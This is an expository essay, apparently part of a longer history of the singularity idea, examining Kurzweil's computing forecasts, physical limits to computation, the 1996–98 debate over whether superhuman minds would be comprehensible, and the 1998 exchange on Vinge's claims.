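AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, raises two further objections. The first is that Kurzweil compares the computing power made in one year with the total stock of human brains, when he should use the total stock of computing power. This probably makes little difference if hardware lasts only a few years. The second, more damaging objection is that he doesn't explain why making as much computing power each year as all human brains have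 would leave life broadly as it was, while making a billion times as much would transform it. Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold, and his calculation only shows when his trends would cross it.

### The millionfold expansion of 2024

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), gives a smaller number. In Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he expects that merging with superintelligence will end up "expanding our intelligence millions-fold", and the book's publisher, Penguin, advertises a millionfold enhancement by 2045. According to the Publishers Weekly review, the method is to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. A Porsche profile of Kurzweil describes the millionfold increase as one in computing power.

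The billionfold figure from 2005 compares one year's worldwide production of computing power with all human brains, whereas the millionfold figure compares one person after enhancement with the same person before. If an ordinary brain has 10¹⁶ cps, the enhanced person would have 10²². Ten billion such people would need 10³² cps in total, a thousandth of what the earlier book predicted the world would produce in 2045 alone.

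The 2024 figure is about a million times smaller than a more comparable number in the 2005 book, where Kurzweil described the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions" through merger with machines.

### What physics allows

Physics limits how far exponential growth in computing power can continue. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed that matter cannot process information faster than its energy divided by Planck's constant, *h*, which relates energy to frequency in quantum mechanics. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's *E* = *mc*², so Bremermann's limit for a kilogram is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time.

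Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gave a similar figure with a stronger justification. To perform a logical operation, a computer must change a physical state, for example by flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had shown that a system with average energy *E* takes at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where *ħ* is *h* divided by 2π. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second. For a kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's limit. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each one runs proportionately slower.

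Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, did not expect anyone to build this "ultimate laptop". It would have to turn all its matter into energy to use its full memory, and it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing those errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. For ordinary matter he estimated 10⁴⁰ operations per second, assuming about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei that each store one bit, with at most 10¹⁵ operations per second on each bit. Kurzweil assumed a hundred times as many bits, which put the ceiling for a cool one-kilogram computer at 10⁴² operations per second. He expected engineers eventually to get very close to the ultimate limit.

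Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is about 5 × 10³⁴ times Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ for the human brain. The ratio is 5 × 10³⁶ with Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, and 5 × 10³¹ with the 10¹⁹ figure. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is still 10²⁴ times Kurzweil's estimate. The brain weighs closer to 1.5 kilograms, but the difference is negligible at this scale. Any limit to intelligence just above the human level would therefore have to come from something other than the physics of computing speed.

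In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999) examined computers the size of planets and larger, which are limited by the density of their parts, their switching speed, the heat they give off and the time signals take to cross them. His "Zeus" is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material, 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It would perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, or 10²³ times the combined rate of all human brains on Kurzweil's figures, though Sandberg thought this estimate might be far too low. That rate is still below Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram, because Zeus computes with molecules and keeps its matter intact.

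Heat limits how Zeus can use those operations. Erasing a bit always gives off some heat, and at 4 kelvin Zeus could radiate away the heat from erasing at most 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. Nearly all its computing would therefore have to be reversible, meaning that it erases nothing along the way.

Because of signal delays, Zeus might be better described as a civilisation than as a single superintelligence. Light would take 0.03 seconds to travel from its centre to its surface, long enough for each processor to perform thirty billion steps. Sandberg suggested that a large mind could cope as the human brain does, with fast local parts doing most of the processing and slower ones supervising. He calculated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. By the same reasoning, faster minds would have to be smaller, and one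 running a million times faster would have to fit within thirty metres.

Sandberg also sketched "Uranos", a swarm of machines around a star, which would perform 10⁵¹ operations per second, and "Chronos", made by collapsing a cluster of stars, which would perform 10⁸⁵. He left out the limits of software and learning, which he acknowledged might be harder to overcome than the physical ones. He declined to predict what such machines would be used for, since that would depend on the needs and desires of whoever built them.

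### Seeing past the event horizon

Kurzweil uses Vinge's comparison with a black hole but draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he asks how people with brains of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ cps could imagine what a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ cps, his figure for 2099, would think and do. He answers that physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, and argues that our thinking is likewise powerful enough to yield "meaningful insights into the implications of the Singularity".

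Physicists can draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole because they have a theory of gravity that they have tested elsewhere. For the singularity, Kurzweil relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially. He admitted that nobody can predict which project or company will succeed, but compared technology to a gas, whose overall properties are predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. If his trends hold, they support a forecast of how much computing power there will be, but they are less help in predicting what a superintelligence would do with it. The motions of molecules average out, but the decisions of one very powerful mind, or of many minds with the same goal, may not.

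He was also confident because he expected the superhuman minds to be us. He wrote that after the merger with machines "ours will still be a human civilization", and that only unenhanced people, who included all his readers in 2005, would be unable to follow technical progress. The book includes conversations with a woman from 2104 who has millions of dollars' worth of computing. When her 2004 self remarks that she doesn't sound very bright, she replies, "I'm trying to relate on your level." With this joke he more or less concedes that nobody could write such a character, as John Campbell had told Vinge.

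### A lot of very fast insects

Kurzweil himself gave a reason to doubt that operations per second measure intelligence. By his calculation, the particles in a one-kilogram rock change state about 10⁴² times per second, which is 10¹⁶ times his total for all human brains, yet the rock is not intelligent. He explained that its activity is essentially random and that a computer's has to be organised. The source of that organisation is therefore the important question.

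Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology and the future, argued in a 1998 comment on Vinge's Singularity that more computing power would not be enough to produce greater intelligence. If we could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and in forty years had a million times the memory and speed, we would only have a lot of very fast insects. Moravec's scale puts the same factor of a million between a housefly, which he equated with a 100-MIPS robot, and a human, whom he rated at 100 million MIPS. Chislenko thought that going further would take better design methods, which would have to come from slow human designers or from automated evolution. Evolution would also be slow where each trial took a long time, and dangerous where a failed trial could wreck a power station.

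Moravec had evidence that more hardware can lead to better programs. When computers ran at about 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of each letter. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs learned everything from examples. The extra computing power made learning practical, so nobody had to design each improvement, but someone still had to devise the learning methods. Moravec's examples also went no higher than about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

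In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He thought there would be effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts replied that he had not compared progress in understanding the brain with progress in hardware, so it was unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

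If Kurzweil's plan worked, it would answer Chislenko's objection, because the hardware would be running a human mind and not an insect's. A billion times more computing power would then give us a vast number of human minds, or fewer but much faster ones. Operations per second are a reasonable measure of faster minds, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, but not of strong superhumanity. Kurzweil believed that machines would find better ways of thinking by redesigning themselves, but his calculation for 2045 doesn't estimate how much better those would be.

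## Yudkowsky's 1996 essay and the dispute over what humans can comprehend

Nine years before Kurzweil's book came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to describe minds that think better, not just faster. As a teenager, he borrowed Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading that the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He thought Vinge was right, and that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

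A few months later Yudkowsky published an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He announced it in November 1996 to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. His message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), described the essay as an attempt to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Within weeks another list member, Damien Sullivan, argued that no such beings could exist, because people can in principle understand anything that any mind can.

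### The halving series

The essay opens with an argument about speed, which Papworth (2005) copied onto a blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Chalmers later used the same argument for his speed explosion. If AIs design the computers they run on, the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take four years. Yudkowsky combined this with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at the year 2021.

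The sum is finite because Yudkowsky assumed every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The intervals are then 2, *r*, *r*²/2 and so on, and for *r* below 2 they add up to 4/(2 − *r*) years. With *r* = 1 the total is Yudkowsky's four years, and with *r* = 1.5 it is eight. With *r* = 2, the AIs' extra speed only just offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two years, as it did before there were any AIs, and the sum is infinite.

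Yudkowsky also assumed that faster computers would speed up all of the work. If each new generation of chips took three months to build, however fast the designers thought, no interval could be shorter than three months. He later accepted a version of this point for human engineers. In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he estimated that giving engineers at the chip-maker Intel far more powerful computers would shorten the doubling time only from eighteen months to about seventeen, because computing power was not their main constraint. AIs running on the chips they design would gain more, but they would still have to wait for the factory. Papworth compared the 1996 forecast to a joke about Elvis impersonators, in which their numbers had grown from 170 to 85,000 and at that rate would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

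### Smartness and Perceptual Transcends

Even if the series is right, it only yields fast minds. To describe better minds, Yudkowsky needed a definition of intelligence that did not mention speed. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he quoted the essay's definition to the list, which measures smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. The definition relies on "semantic primitives", the ideas that a mind takes in without having to break them into parts and combines into larger structures.

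| | Finding it unaided | Following it once shown |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | obvious | obvious in retrospect |
| Structures built from primitives | inventable | comprehensible |

Yudkowsky compared the difference between the columns to the difference between P and NP in the theory of computation. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that efficiently. A jigsaw puzzle may take a weekend to complete, but most people can check a completed one at a glance.

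A Perceptual Transcend happens when the mental structures of one generation become the primitives, or basic units of thought, of the next. Something similar happens on a small scale when people learn to read. A child assembles the word "elephant" from its letters, whereas an adult sees the word at once and can think about the sentence. In a Perceptual Transcend, this would happen to every structure a mind could hold. Everything people can now comprehend would become obvious in retrospect, and everything they can now invent would be obvious. Yudkowsky thought a mind that had undergone this change would perceive all human knowledge in a single flash, as we perceive a picture.

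Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, but left open whether the new mind could invent qualitatively new kinds of structure from its new primitives. In the worst case, all progress would become automatic, with no conscious creativity. He considered one Perceptual Transcend a Singularity for all practical purposes. He did not expect a second, because he had thought of the idea in about thirty seconds and the superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would probably find something better.

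A member of the list objected that this "measure of smartness" did not measure anything, and that intelligence was probably a cluster of separate skills. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that there could be many kinds of primitive. One person might be good with visual images but have trouble with motor skills, while another might be good at tracing single causal links but unable to form long chains of them. He suggested that the SAT, an American college entrance test, measured the ability to trace single causal links, and that a Rubik's Cube might measure ability with visual primitives. These tests compare people with one another, so they give little indication of how far above people a Power would be. The definition allows one mind to be a whole level above another but has no unit for the distance between levels.

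The essay used very large numbers to convey scale, including Graham's number, which the mathematician Ronald Graham used as an upper limit in a proof. The number is defined using arrows. 3↑3 means 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 means 3 raised to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is the first of 64 stages, each of which gives the number of arrows in the next, and the last stage gives Graham's number. Yudkowsky thought people were as poorly equipped to appreciate the Singularity as a chimpanzee is to visualise this number.

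The comparison to Graham's number vividly shows how quickly imagination fails, but it is no evidence that any mind could be that far ahead of ours. The number is also an awkward example of something incomprehensible, because its definition fits in a paragraph and Graham could prove a theorem with it, even though nobody can picture it or write it out in digits.

### The universality argument

Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist, wrote in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* on 1 December 1996 that he was leaning towards the idea that a self-aware mind could be universal in the way that some computers are (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996). If so, the Singularity would lose its philosophical point, though not entirely its practical one. He also doubted the common claim that someone from a few thousand years ago could not understand our society. He thought many adults would be terribly confused, but a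 child from that time would presumably grow up here like any other. He asked whether the world after the Singularity was supposed to baffle even people raised in it.

The universality in question comes from Alan Turing. In 1936 he described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if it has the other's rules written on its tape. Sullivan's argument, which he developed over several messages, has five steps:

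1. Whatever a superhuman mind does when it thinks is a computation. People who expect AI to produce such minds already assume this.
2. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with pencil, paper and patience can act as a universal machine.
4. A person could therefore carry out every step of a superhuman mind's thinking.
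5. Someone who can do that can understand the thinking, at least in principle.

Sullivan (July 1998) put this in one sentence in *Re: The Singularity*: "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." He allowed one exception, that the person might run out of memory.

Sullivan, writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), still expected Powers to be, in Yudkowsky's terms, vastly smarter than people in what they could invent and what they found obvious, but no better at comprehending. He compared people to FlooP, a programming language in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A weaker language, BlooP, allows only loops whose length is fixed in advance. FlooP allows loops of any length, which makes it universal. Hofstadter also imagined a more powerful language, GlooP, but concluded that it does not exist. Someone who extrapolated from the improvement of FlooP over BlooP would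 therefore wrongly expect a language more powerful than FlooP.

Sullivan agreed with Vinge that a sped-up dog mind would not reach human thought, even if it ran for a billion years, and pointed out that many Turing machines could never imitate a universal one. In his view, dogs are below the threshold for universality and people are above it, so we can't infer anything about minds above people from the gap between dogs and people.

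Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, found it hard to believe in a superintelligence that he could understand to any meaningful extent. If he could, either it would not be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. Sullivan replied that a mind could be bigger and faster and still be understandable, "both in principle and (eventually) in detail", though the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it arrived, as when an old processor tries to decrypt keys that a much newer one changes every day. He did not deny that there could be a Singularity of some kind. If someone turned the Earth into a giant brain to solve a game of FreeCell, he wrote, he would find that entirely comprehensible and still call it a Singularity.

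The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), writing that he had real trouble with the notion that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. He argued that the same reasoning might wrongly lead us to expect some kind of computer to surpass Turing machines by as much as they surpass finite automata, which have only a fixed amount of memory. Computer scientists know that above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other. He agreed that a human who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, but he thought we could still understand such a person's history "by playing it in extreme slow motion", although a single day would take 27 years to replay.

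In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science-fiction writer Greg Egan said that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but he believed we could understand it given enough patience and "a very large notebook".

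The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gave the argument a different basis in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He held that people are universal explainers, able to create any explanation that any being could create. If an idea required more speed or memory than our brains have, he argued, we could add both with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. To say that an idea is beyond us for some other reason is, in his view, to claim that part of the world cannot be explained, which he compared to an appeal to the supernatural.

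Deutsch's version avoids step 5, the weakest step in Sullivan's, because it concerns the ability to explain rather than the ability to carry out instructions. But Deutsch then has to show that this ability has no upper limit. The success of science so far is some evidence, though it covers only what people have managed to explain. His argument also depends on how much help he allows. A person who relies on computers to hold most of an explanation may not understand it as an unaided reader would, and a person with an enlarged brain no longer shows what present humans can comprehend. The economist Robin Hanson argued for a similar conclusion in 1998 from people's general ability with language.

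### Why Yudkowsky thought simulation was not enough

Yudkowsky first replied, in December 1996, that Powers would think in primitives that our brains could not comprehend and "could only simulate through billions of years of labor". He therefore considered the equivalence of universal machines "practically irrelevant". Sullivan answered that Yudkowsky had just conceded his point, since he had only ever claimed that such simulation was possible. Sullivan thought that being able to reproduce a thought, however slowly, was enough to count as comprehending it, and Yudkowsky did not.

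Yudkowsky (1998) gave fuller reasons in *Singularity Analysis*. He imagined a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states could produce. A person with unlimited paper and time could work through it. But the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons, so he argued that it could not represent the behaviour of the whole process. The person would understand small pieces but would never notice, let alone explain, the properties of the whole. The brain would no more understand the program it was running than silicon atoms understand the chip they make up. He added that someone might train a dog to push the tokens of a Turing machine around. Even if he simulated all of another person's neurons by hand, he wrote, he would probably never glimpse that person's high-level thoughts.

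The dog example is a strong objection to step 5. The philosopher John Searle had used a similar case in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle concluded that computation is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker conclusion that the person doing the computation by hand may not understand it, whether or not the simulated mind does.

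The comparison of 10¹⁸ states with 10¹⁴ synapses is less convincing. People understand many systems with far more parts than they can hold in mind, by finding a shorter description that omits most of them. Yudkowsky ruled out a shorter program by stipulating that no smaller machine could produce the same output, but he doubted that the Singularity would involve anything like that. He therefore relied more on a second argument, about how densely ideas can be connected. A clever enough mind might write a short program, or form a model with only a few dozen components, in which so many properties interacted on so many levels that a human brain could not grasp it. Extra paper would not help, because the components would already fit on one sheet. Yudkowsky gave no example of such a model, so the argument shows only that one is conceivable.

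He called this the complexity barrier and described a second, the simplicity barrier. Most details of human life are historical accidents. People who speculate about the Singularity tend to start with the present world and alter it, as a programmer revises old code, but a superintelligence could rebuild from nothing. Yudkowsky concluded that an argument about life after the Singularity is sound only if one could explain it to an AI that started with no assumptions. This barrier concerns prediction more than comprehension, because people might fully understand a rebuilt world once they saw it, yet have had no way to foresee it.

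By 1998 Yudkowsky was claiming less than when he announced the essay. He allowed that the behaviour of superhuman minds towards people might "obey a few simple rules that anyone can understand". He said he might even bet on it, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers.

### One second of thought, by hand

Yudkowsky's figures for the brain can be used to estimate how long Sullivan's method would take. He put the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ and the speed of neurons at 200 hertz. If every synapse needs updating 200 times a second, one second of brain activity takes 2 × 10¹⁶ updates. A person doing one update per second without stopping would need about 630 million years to complete them, and more than three billion years for a thought that lasted five seconds. With one number for each synapse and 3,000 numbers to a page, a single snapshot of the brain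 would fill 33 billion pages of Egan's notebook, a stack of paper about 1,700 kilometres high.

Sullivan is right that a person could do any one of those updates and that a bigger brain would only add more of them, but nobody could finish them all, as Yudkowsky says. The estimate also supports his view that finishing would not amount to comprehension. Suppose that during those five seconds the brain's owner, an ordinary human, notices that it is raining and decides to take an umbrella. A friend who heard that thought in words would understand it in a moment, but somebody who spent three billion years updating synapses might never discover that it was about an umbrella. Aaronson's slow-motion replay takes far less time than the calculation by hand because the fast person already thinks in our terms.

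How long a thought takes to simulate is a poor guide to how long it takes to understand. A person reading ten pages a day would need a hundred days to read a thousand-page explanation. To resolve the dispute, the two sides would have to establish whether every thought of a superhuman mind has an explanation short enough for a person to read, in concepts a person can learn. Neither the universality of computers nor the size of the brain settles that question. Proofs written by AI could provide some evidence.

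A smaller calculation led to a similar argument on the list. In December 1996 James Rogers wrote that he could work out 5203¹²⁷ by hand, and could show what a computer's circuits were doing at every step. Clark (1996), in *Singularity Worship*, replied that Rogers could do this for any single step but not for every one, which is a fair point against Sullivan's step 4. Clark also said that the universe would end before Rogers could find the prime factors of the result, but he was wrong. The number has 472 digits, but 5203 is 11 × 11 × 43, so the only prime factors of 5203¹²⁷ are 11 and 43, and they can be found without doing the multiplication.

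Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, gave an example of a process that people understand but could never simulate. He first objected to the claim at the end of Sullivan's essay that "All undamaged human beings, and other sentiences, share the same area of comprehensibility". Nielsen (1998) wrote that universal machines can all compute the same things, but some may need far more resources than others. An ordinary computer might need more matter than the observable universe contains to simulate a quantum computer with a few hundred quantum bits. If the brain is an ordinary computer, a mind that used quantum computation could have thoughts that no human could follow step by step, even with every atom in the universe available to record the steps.

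The next day, after Hanson asked whether this was the relevant sense of "incomprehensible", Nielsen said he did not think so. He gave the example of Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. Researchers believe that no brain or ordinary computer could efficiently follow its operations in detail, yet Shor invented the method and proved that it works. Nielsen still thought the example refuted Sullivan's claim, but he also considered it worthwhile to try to envision a future with superintelligences. He hoped for general principles about them, like those of thermodynamics, which describe a gas without tracking its molecules.

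Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete", which includes both the 1996 essay and the 1998 reply to Sullivan. He did not say which of their arguments had failed. His later theory concerned how people can predict what a smarter mind will achieve without predicting its actions.

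## The 1998 exchange that narrowed Vinge's claim

Robin Hanson thought people talked about the singularity a great deal without examining it, because their conversations never stayed on one topic for long. In 1998, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. They included Hanson himself, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and several regulars of the Extropians mailing list. Thirteen people sent comments, but Good, Moravec and Minsky did not. Vinge answered all thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a discussion on the mailing list.

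Vinge noticed that people had mostly doubted, in his earlier conversations, that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. In the 1998 exchange, they most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Bostrom's three claims and the track hypothesis

Nick Bostrom was already looking for ways to forecast the distant future when he commented on Vinge's claim. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had proposed a new type of philosophy "whose aim is prediction". In his comment, Bostrom separated three ideas that people called the singularity. Verticality is an extremely steep rise in the speed of technological progress, Superintelligence is the arrival of minds far above ours, and Unpredictability is our inability to know what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition.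 If the first two came true and people could still foresee much of what followed, it was unclear whether Vinge would say that no singularity had happened or that one had happened but he had misdescribed it.

Bostrom called Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible to get, not just scarce. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. The claim could be discouraging and still be true, so Bostrom offered some predictions to show that it was false.

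Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation spreading through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because they have become too strange to interact with. The prediction assumes that more matter and energy would help the superintelligence get something it wants. Bostrom did not defend that assumption in 1998, but he did in his 2012 paper on the motives of superintelligent machines. He also expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if several independent agents competed, but he suspected that there might be only one.

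Bostrom's most ambitious prediction was that history would settle into a state of the world that contains as much as possible of some particular value. He argued that people could influence what the first superintelligence wants, because they would create it or become it. It would have the technology to make the world fit its wishes, and he saw no reason for it to abandon its most basic values just because it was intelligent. He therefore proposed listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value would correspond to one possible final state. He called the prediction the track hypothesis, because once events were on a track they would follow it to the end.

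Bostrom pointed out that knowing the track might not tell us much. For example, we might struggle to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and have no idea what such pleasure would feel like. He accepted that posthumans, the beings that come after us, could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he thought unenhanced people might still predict much of what posthumans do.

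The track hypothesis largely replaces a question about superhuman minds with one about the people who build them. Its weakest point is that it requires the number of tracks to be small. Bostrom said that a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. He allowed that makers might give a superintelligence the wrong values by accident, but he treated this as a serious mistake outside the normal case. If such mistakes are likely, the possible goals are not limited to those that influential people hold, and nobody could list them all. This objection does not affect his conditional claim that someone who knows the goal of a very powerful and stable agent can say a good deal about the result.

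### Goldfish and insects

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison itself. He thought it assumed that all creatures can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence and that none can understand anything ranked much higher. He argued that the sciences of mind describe intelligence as having many dimensions and distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Humans became general systems when they acquired general language. According to Hanson, goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot understand anything abstract, and the size of the gap in intelligence matters little. A mind that can think abstractly and knows enough about minds in general should be able to understand the general nature of a more capable one.

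This is close to Sullivan's universality argument, but Hanson claimed only that we could understand a superhuman mind's general nature. That doesn't require simulating the mind by hand or following its thoughts. A person can know exactly how a chess program searches for moves and still not see why a particular move is good.

Some of Hanson's support for the argument was weak. He wrote that even very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail, and that CYC, a large hand-built collection of common-sense facts, needed less detail than most. But if storing statements and drawing conclusions from them counts as understanding, it means little to say that people could understand a superintelligence. He argued more convincingly that groups of people already understand things too complex for any member to understand alone. This works when a subject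 divides into parts that different people can learn separately. It would not help with the kind of mental model Yudkowsky imagined in his own reply to the critics, in which a few dozen parts all affect one another.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the list in July, Hanson (1998) had argued that existing concepts already let us imagine many possible minds, each with its own strengths. To establish that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible in the way that matters, Vinge's side would need to show that the world would start producing creatures we cannot now imagine before it had built many of those we can, and that the unimaginable ones would be the important ones. Nobody in the exchange had evidence either way. Hanson admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation.

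In the open discussion, Hal Finney, a programmer whom Hanson had invited, instead supposed that we really might be like insects to a superhuman mind and asked what would follow. Insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts play a similar role because they contain a rough model of the world. A butterfly can find flowers and avoid predators, and it treats a person as a large animal that may be dangerous. This is a fairly good prediction, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived in our company, often to our detriment. Finney concluded that we might correctly predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

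Finney's argument refutes the idea that a vast gap in intelligence rules out all prediction, but it is not very reassuring. He judged the insects by their own model, which leaves out pesticides and the ploughing of meadows, and these threaten butterflies more than collectors do. Insects also inherited their instincts from many generations that lived among large animals, but people would have no such history with superhuman minds.

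### Limits that apply to any mind

Michael Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that we make a prediction when we give unequal probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, Nielsen thought it "ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions" about a world dominated by AI.

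Someone who knows nothing can also assign unequal probabilities, so the definition is of little use unless there are good reasons for them. Nielsen looked for such reasons in the limits on what any mind or machine can do. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so very likely no superintelligence will ever signal faster than light. In 1982, two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proofs used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may discover many more limits on future technology by working out what existing theories imply.

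Nielsen also gave an example from computer science called Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. He wrote that there was a proof that neither classical nor quantum computers can solve it efficiently. This overstated the result, because the proof covers ordinary deterministic computers and in 1998 nobody had extended it to quantum ones. But the proof applies to every program a deterministic computer could run, so a superintelligence running on one could not solve the hardest cases efficiently.

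Vinge accepted the general point. He recalled that he, or one of his characters, had said that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable. Two decades later, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cited Nielsen's and Bostrom's comments in a survey of what might be predictable about intelligent systems.

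Such limits rule out some futures but leave an enormous number open. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is already hard to forecast in our own society.

Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over at all. Very intelligent people do not always seek power, he wrote, and "Feynman never ran for President". Humans and bacteria both have a claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. If the machines wanted a niche that people do not use, parts of human life might stay as predictable as they are now. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but he worried that second- and third-rate ones would be left behind with us. Bostrom's wave of colonisation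 is a more direct problem for Nielsen's argument, because machines spreading through space in search of matter would have a use for the Earth.

### A surge or a singularity

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, doubted that events would move as fast as Vinge expected, and wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He was sure that machines would reach the human level, but did not think superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves more intelligent. Machines that thought faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and to change the world they would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity began to show.

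The comparison with cognitive scientists is not very convincing, because scientists cannot copy their own brains, alter the copies and test which work better. The point about experiments and institutions is stronger, but it concerns how soon the effects would arrive. More himself allowed that enormous improvements in intelligence might come over years, decades or centuries. Minds that took a century to develop could be as far above us as minds that took a week.

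Hanson challenged the runaway process itself. People who expect an explosion, he wrote, often imagine an engineer who makes itself 1 per cent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do the same again sooner. This assumes that each improvement is as hard as the last, but if the engineer makes the easiest ones first, the later ones will be harder. He gave several examples:

- Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of more schooling eventually declines.
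- Factory workers get better with practice, but more and more slowly.
- Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.
- Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips did not improve any faster, because the chips also became harder to design.

In the open discussion, Hanson used similar evidence against Yudkowsky's halving series. He noted that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time for computer hardware. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as a scenario. He still expected an explosion, but because of nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought.

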